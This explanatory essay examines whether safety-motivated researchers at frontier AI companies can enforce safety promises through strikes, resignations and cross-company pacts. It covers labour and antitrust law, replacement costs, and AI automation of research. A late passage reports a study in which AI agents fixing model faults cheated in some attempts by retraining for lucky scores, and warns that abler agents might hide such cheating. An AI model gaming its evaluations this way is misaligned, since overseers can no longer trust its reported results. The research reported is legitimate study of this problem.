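A company can hire permanent replacements during a strike over working conditions, but the strikers remain employees and have a right to return when suitable jobs open up. The law protects strikers slightly more than Alexander suggests when he says a company can fill their jobs and then fire them.

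Executives who like his idea of an internal body that makes their promises believable would have to be careful, because the Act forbids a company to control or fund an organization that negotiates with it on employees' behalf over working conditions. OpenAI couldn't, for example, set up and pay for an "OpenAI Research Council" to do that. Employees would have to start it themselves, and an informal group has no legal power to make the company bargain.

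Alexander answers most of these difficulties by arguing that researchers don't really need the law. A company would hesitate to fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable people at once, even if the law allowed it, and the publicity would be terrible. He may be right about dozens, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in one day. A case about an unlawful dismissal can also take years, and Alexander thinks AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

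### Can staff at rival companies agree to slow down?

OpenAI's researchers have less reason to refuse a dangerous project if they expect Anthropic's researchers to build it anyway. An agreement between staff at different companies could solve this problem, which staff at one company can't solve alone. Alexander proposes that the two groups each promise to strike if their own employer goes ahead. Neither company would then have to fear that the other would build it first, though Meta or a Chinese developer still might.

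Executives find such agreements difficult because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make deals that unreasonably restrict trade. The Irish Times reports that AI companies fear they would break this law by agreeing with each other to pause development. Alexander argues that unions get less scrutiny, which is broadly true. Laws passed in 1914 and 1932 exempt much union activity, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that the exemption applied when a union acted in its own interest and didn't combine with non-labor groups.

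That last condition is a serious obstacle to his plan. In 1945, the Court ruled against an electrical workers' union in New York that had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep out competitors. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to make the deal they couldn't make themselves, a court might well treat it the same way. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover researchers who wanted to protect the public rather than their own jobs or pay.

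Alexander acknowledges that his example may be borderline illegal, but says he would welcome it anyway. He expects a court case to bring good publicity and to end only after AGI arrives, and he thinks any penalties would be weak. He seems too optimistic about the penalties, because someone who wins a private antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and delaying a frontier model could cost a company billions of dollars. Employees should get legal advice before they make such a deal.

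Employees can join staff at rival companies in asking the government to act. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law generally doesn't prevent competitors from lobbying together, even for rules that would restrict competition. A joint letter like *Pacing the Frontier* therefore carries much less legal risk than a joint strike, but it can succeed only if the government agrees.

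## How hard are safety-motivated researchers to replace?

A company can ignore a threat to quit or strike if it can manage without the people making the threat. In the earlier examples, every departure cost the company the same $15 million, but replacement cost varies widely between researchers. It is probably much lower for most safety researchers than for capabilities researchers, which weakens the case that safety teams can enforce safety promises.

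### What a departure costs

The table uses invented figures to divide the cost of losing one researcher of each kind into four parts. Lost knowledge includes things nobody wrote down, such as which promising ideas have already failed. The figures are for a case where losing the capabilities researcher delays a new model by one day. In the earlier example of a model that raises Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a day's delay costs about $22 million.

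| Cost to the company | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a successor | $4 million | $1 million |
| Delay | $22 million | $0 |
| Lost knowledge | $4 million | $3 million |
| Gain to a rival | $10 million | $1 million |
| Total | $40 million | $5 million |

How much a researcher's departure hurts the company depends mostly on how long it delays a release. If the company keeps a promise to test its model before release, losing the person who runs the test could delay the release. But she is threatening to leave if the company breaks the promise, and if it skips the test, it doesn't need anyone to run it, so her departure is less likely to cause a delay.

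Losing some safety researchers would hurt a developer at least a little. California requires large developers to follow their current safety frameworks, so they need people to run the tests those frameworks list. Alignment research also has some commercial value. But a rival gains less by hiring safety researchers than by hiring other researchers, since companies often publish safety research.

Economists have studied how losing a leading scientist affects a team by looking at sudden deaths, since a resignation may be a symptom of trouble the team already had. In 2010, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang examined 112 eminent life scientists who died early. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. For a scientist with 20 co-authors, that would be like losing the output of 1 to 1.6 more people.

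The loss can be larger in close-knit teams. In 2018, Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell found that eight years after an American inventor died, co-inventors' patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. But when Fabian Waldinger studied Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists from its universities, he found no fall in the output of colleagues who remained in the same departments. A departure seems to hurt direct collaborators much more than people who worked nearby.

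These studies suggest that losing a star does substantial but rarely crippling harm. They may understate the harm to an AI company, because a researcher who quits, unlike one who dies, can join a competitor, and because universities aren't racing to release a product. Azoulay and other colleagues also found in 2019 that after a star's death, outsiders published more in the star's field, and some of their work was unusually influential. A company that loses its head of alignment might likewise get new people with different ideas, though those ideas wouldn't necessarily make its models safer.

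### The supply of safety researchers

Companies can probably fill junior safety posts fairly easily. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has trained hundreds of people since 2021, and Anthropic has a Fellows Program for people who want to do safety research. Both turn away most applicants. But companies don't publish how many qualified people apply for each post, and a large pool of applicants is little help if few of them can do the job.

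An August 2026 study from the Fellows Program gives a rough idea of how many experienced safety researchers there are. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of ten specific problems. The recruits earned $150 an hour, equivalent to about $300,000 over a full working year. If one study could find 28 people with such narrow qualifications, the total supply can't be tiny.

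But their average experience was only two and a half years. Far fewer people have led a safety team at a frontier developer, and companies often have to recruit them from each other, as OpenAI did when it hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic.

A large supply of safety researchers makes each one easier to replace, but the replacements may care just as much about safety. If 20 people resign over one broken promise and the company hires 20 similar people, it faces the same threat of resignations the next time it considers breaking a promise. A company with plenty of applicants can avoid this by choosing people who want to test its current models over people who doubt that it should build the next one.

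### The opposing threat

A company that keeps a promise to pause could also lose staff. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that a pause would stop the work of capabilities researchers, who often have high status and have been at the company for a long time. They could rally their colleagues, as OpenAI's staff rallied when the board fired Altman. They could also take their skills and inside knowledge to a company that hadn't paused.

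If a company expects to lose some of its best researchers to a less careful competitor when it pauses, it has a strong reason never to pause. Those researchers may speed up the competitor, so a pause could do less for safety than it appears to.

Suppose a company has promised to pause, and its staff are certain to find out if it doesn't. If it breaks the promise, 60 safety researchers would resign, costing the company $5 million each (the figure from the table above), and the damage to future hiring would cost another $100 million. If it pauses, it would lose $500 million in business, and 20 capabilities researchers would leave for a rival, costing it $40 million each, including the delay when training resumes.

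| Who is ready to leave | Cost of breaking the promise | Cost of pausing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 safety researchers if it breaks the promise | $400 million | $500 million | Breaks it |
| The same 60, plus 20 capabilities researchers if it pauses | $400 million | $1.3 billion | Breaks it |
| All of these, plus 23 other capabilities researchers if it breaks the promise | $1.32 billion | $1.3 billion | Pauses |

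In the second row, three times as many people would leave over the broken promise as over the pause, but losing the smaller group would hurt the company far more. Without the 23 capabilities researchers in the last row, it would take 240 safety researchers to make the company pause.

The opposing threat mostly disappears if every major rival pauses too, because the 20 unhappy capabilities researchers would have nowhere better to go. The pause would then cost $500 million, and only three capabilities researchers would have to join the 60 safety researchers to make the company keep its promise.

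A company could also prepare its staff for a pause. The forum post suggests warning them well in advance, planning other work for them and offering paid leave. In a reply, its author proposes giving every employee a "pause role", a project to join if training stops. Another commenter points out that software companies reorganize all the time and that the people who keep the servers running could mostly carry on as before.

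Paid leave is cheap for these companies. Paying 300 capabilities researchers $500,000 a year to do nothing for two years would cost $300 million, less than 2% of the $16.2 billion in revenue lost to a two-year pause in the earlier example. Equity is a bigger problem. As one commenter notes, a stake in future profits loses much of its value if the company stops capabilities work, so the company would have to pay more in cash or buy back shares. That is difficult once staff hold tens of billions of dollars in stock.

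There is little evidence of how capabilities researchers would react. No public evidence shows that they left OpenAI or Anthropic in large numbers when both companies paused some training in 2026. But these pauses were partial, and a researcher couldn't avoid them by moving from one company to the other. They are therefore weak evidence of how researchers would react to a long pause at a single company.

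### Do capabilities researchers care about safety?

Threats from worried capabilities researchers, such as Jacob Coxon and the pretraining staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, would have the most force, but counting only the members of safety teams leaves these researchers out.

Surveys suggest such worries are common among AI researchers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

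Most of these people didn't work at frontier developers, though, and people who take jobs there may be more or less worried than average. A worried researcher also won't necessarily resign, as the reactions to Coxon's departure showed. Still, a small minority would be enough. If a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 5% of them would leave over a broken promise to pause, it would lose 50 people, more than twice the 23 that the example requires.

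Nobody seems to have confidentially surveyed frontier researchers about which specific decisions would make them resign. For capabilities researchers, the survey would have to cover pauses as well as broken promises, since some would resign over a pause and some over a broken promise.

### Will AI make researchers easier to replace?

In early 2026, a forum writer argued that staff have power only while their leaving creates a problem the company can't solve another way. If AI can do, hypothetically, 40% of a junior safety researcher's job and that share keeps rising, her threat to quit soon loses its force. The writer guessed that safety researchers might be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, until sometime in 2027.

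A reader objected that automating safety research would change little if companies fund it mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. In that case, safety researchers never had much power of their own, and the important question is when AI can replace those capabilities researchers.

Anthropic's figures suggest that automation is moving quickly. In September 2026, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The research group Epoch AI developed the scale used for these figures, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

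| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI works with no human involved |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A person still supervises the 26% that Claude leads, so Anthropic couldn't necessarily manage without a quarter of its researchers.

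Anthropic also made the measurement itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky. Anthropic had a reason to make Claude look capable, because it sells Claude and was about to list its shares.

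METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, also found a large effect after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI but was very unsure of that number. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so the company's self-assessments don't always exaggerate.

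Outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster.

### Why automation might first make people more valuable

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, researchers with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast, because speeding up one stage of a project leaves people waiting for the next.

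Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent running experiments and 20 spent on a senior researcher's decisions about what to try and which results to believe. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. If she then leaves and her successor needs twice as long for the decisions, it takes 48 days. Her departure makes the project 71% longer, compared with 20% without the AI speedup. The delay is 20 days in both cases, but each day of delay matters more when models improve faster.

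A safety-motivated researcher's power over a developer grows as AI takes over the work around her. But if AI could make her decisions just as well, the developer would lose almost nothing if she left, and she would have little power.

Human judgment still seems to matter at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck there. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

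This favors senior researchers. A junior one who mostly runs experiments that other people have specified is probably losing power already.

### Automated safety research

Some safety work may be especially easy to automate. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and giving in to flattery. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and read their scores. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

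The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the computing power for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

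Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided. Only the agents could see their results and try again. Their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. Researchers at frontier companies might also have done better than these 28. The study came from an Anthropic program and used Anthropic's model for the agents.

A more important limit is that the agents had a scored test for every fault, while the hardest safety problems may have no reliable test. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by training the same model again to try for a higher score by chance, and more capable agents might hide cheating better. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

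A company might therefore need fewer people to fix known faults, but it would still need people to notice unknown ones and judge whether the agents' results are genuine. Staff need the same judgment to tell whether a safeguard is "adequate", so the safety researchers who are hardest to replace may also be the ones best able to recognize a broken promise.

An AI developer may not need many safety-motivated researchers. Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, but only about 50 cases reach a human, few enough for a handful of people to read. Those people would have power if the company couldn't do without them, but it could choose people who were unlikely to make trouble.

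Safety-motivated researchers' power would depend partly on who has to trust them. Executives who just want to know whether a model works can pick reviewers they like. But the company would find it harder to replace independent-minded staff with its own AI if customers, regulators or outside evaluators insisted on hearing from such staff.

### What would show which is right

Departures would provide the clearest evidence of whether automation is weakening researchers' bargaining power. If it is, losing an experienced researcher should delay projects less each year, and companies should try less hard to keep her. If automation is making the remaining researchers more valuable, delays should get longer and counteroffers larger, even while companies hire fewer juniors. Someone would have to track safety and capabilities researchers separately, because AI could replace one group years before the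 other.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes useful statistics, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes on capital, such as computing power, instead of people. A rising capital share wouldn't by itself show that researchers had become easier to replace, because a company can spend ever more on computers while each remaining researcher becomes more important. If researchers spent more of their time on decisions that AI couldn't make, that would be better evidence that they still had power. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all the current evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases.

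The enormous pay packages of October 2026 suggest that companies didn't expect to replace their best capabilities researchers within months, unless they thought those months would decide the race.

These researchers may not stay scarce for long. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation from METR's results puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Researchers who believe the short forecast have a strong reason to use their power while they still have it.
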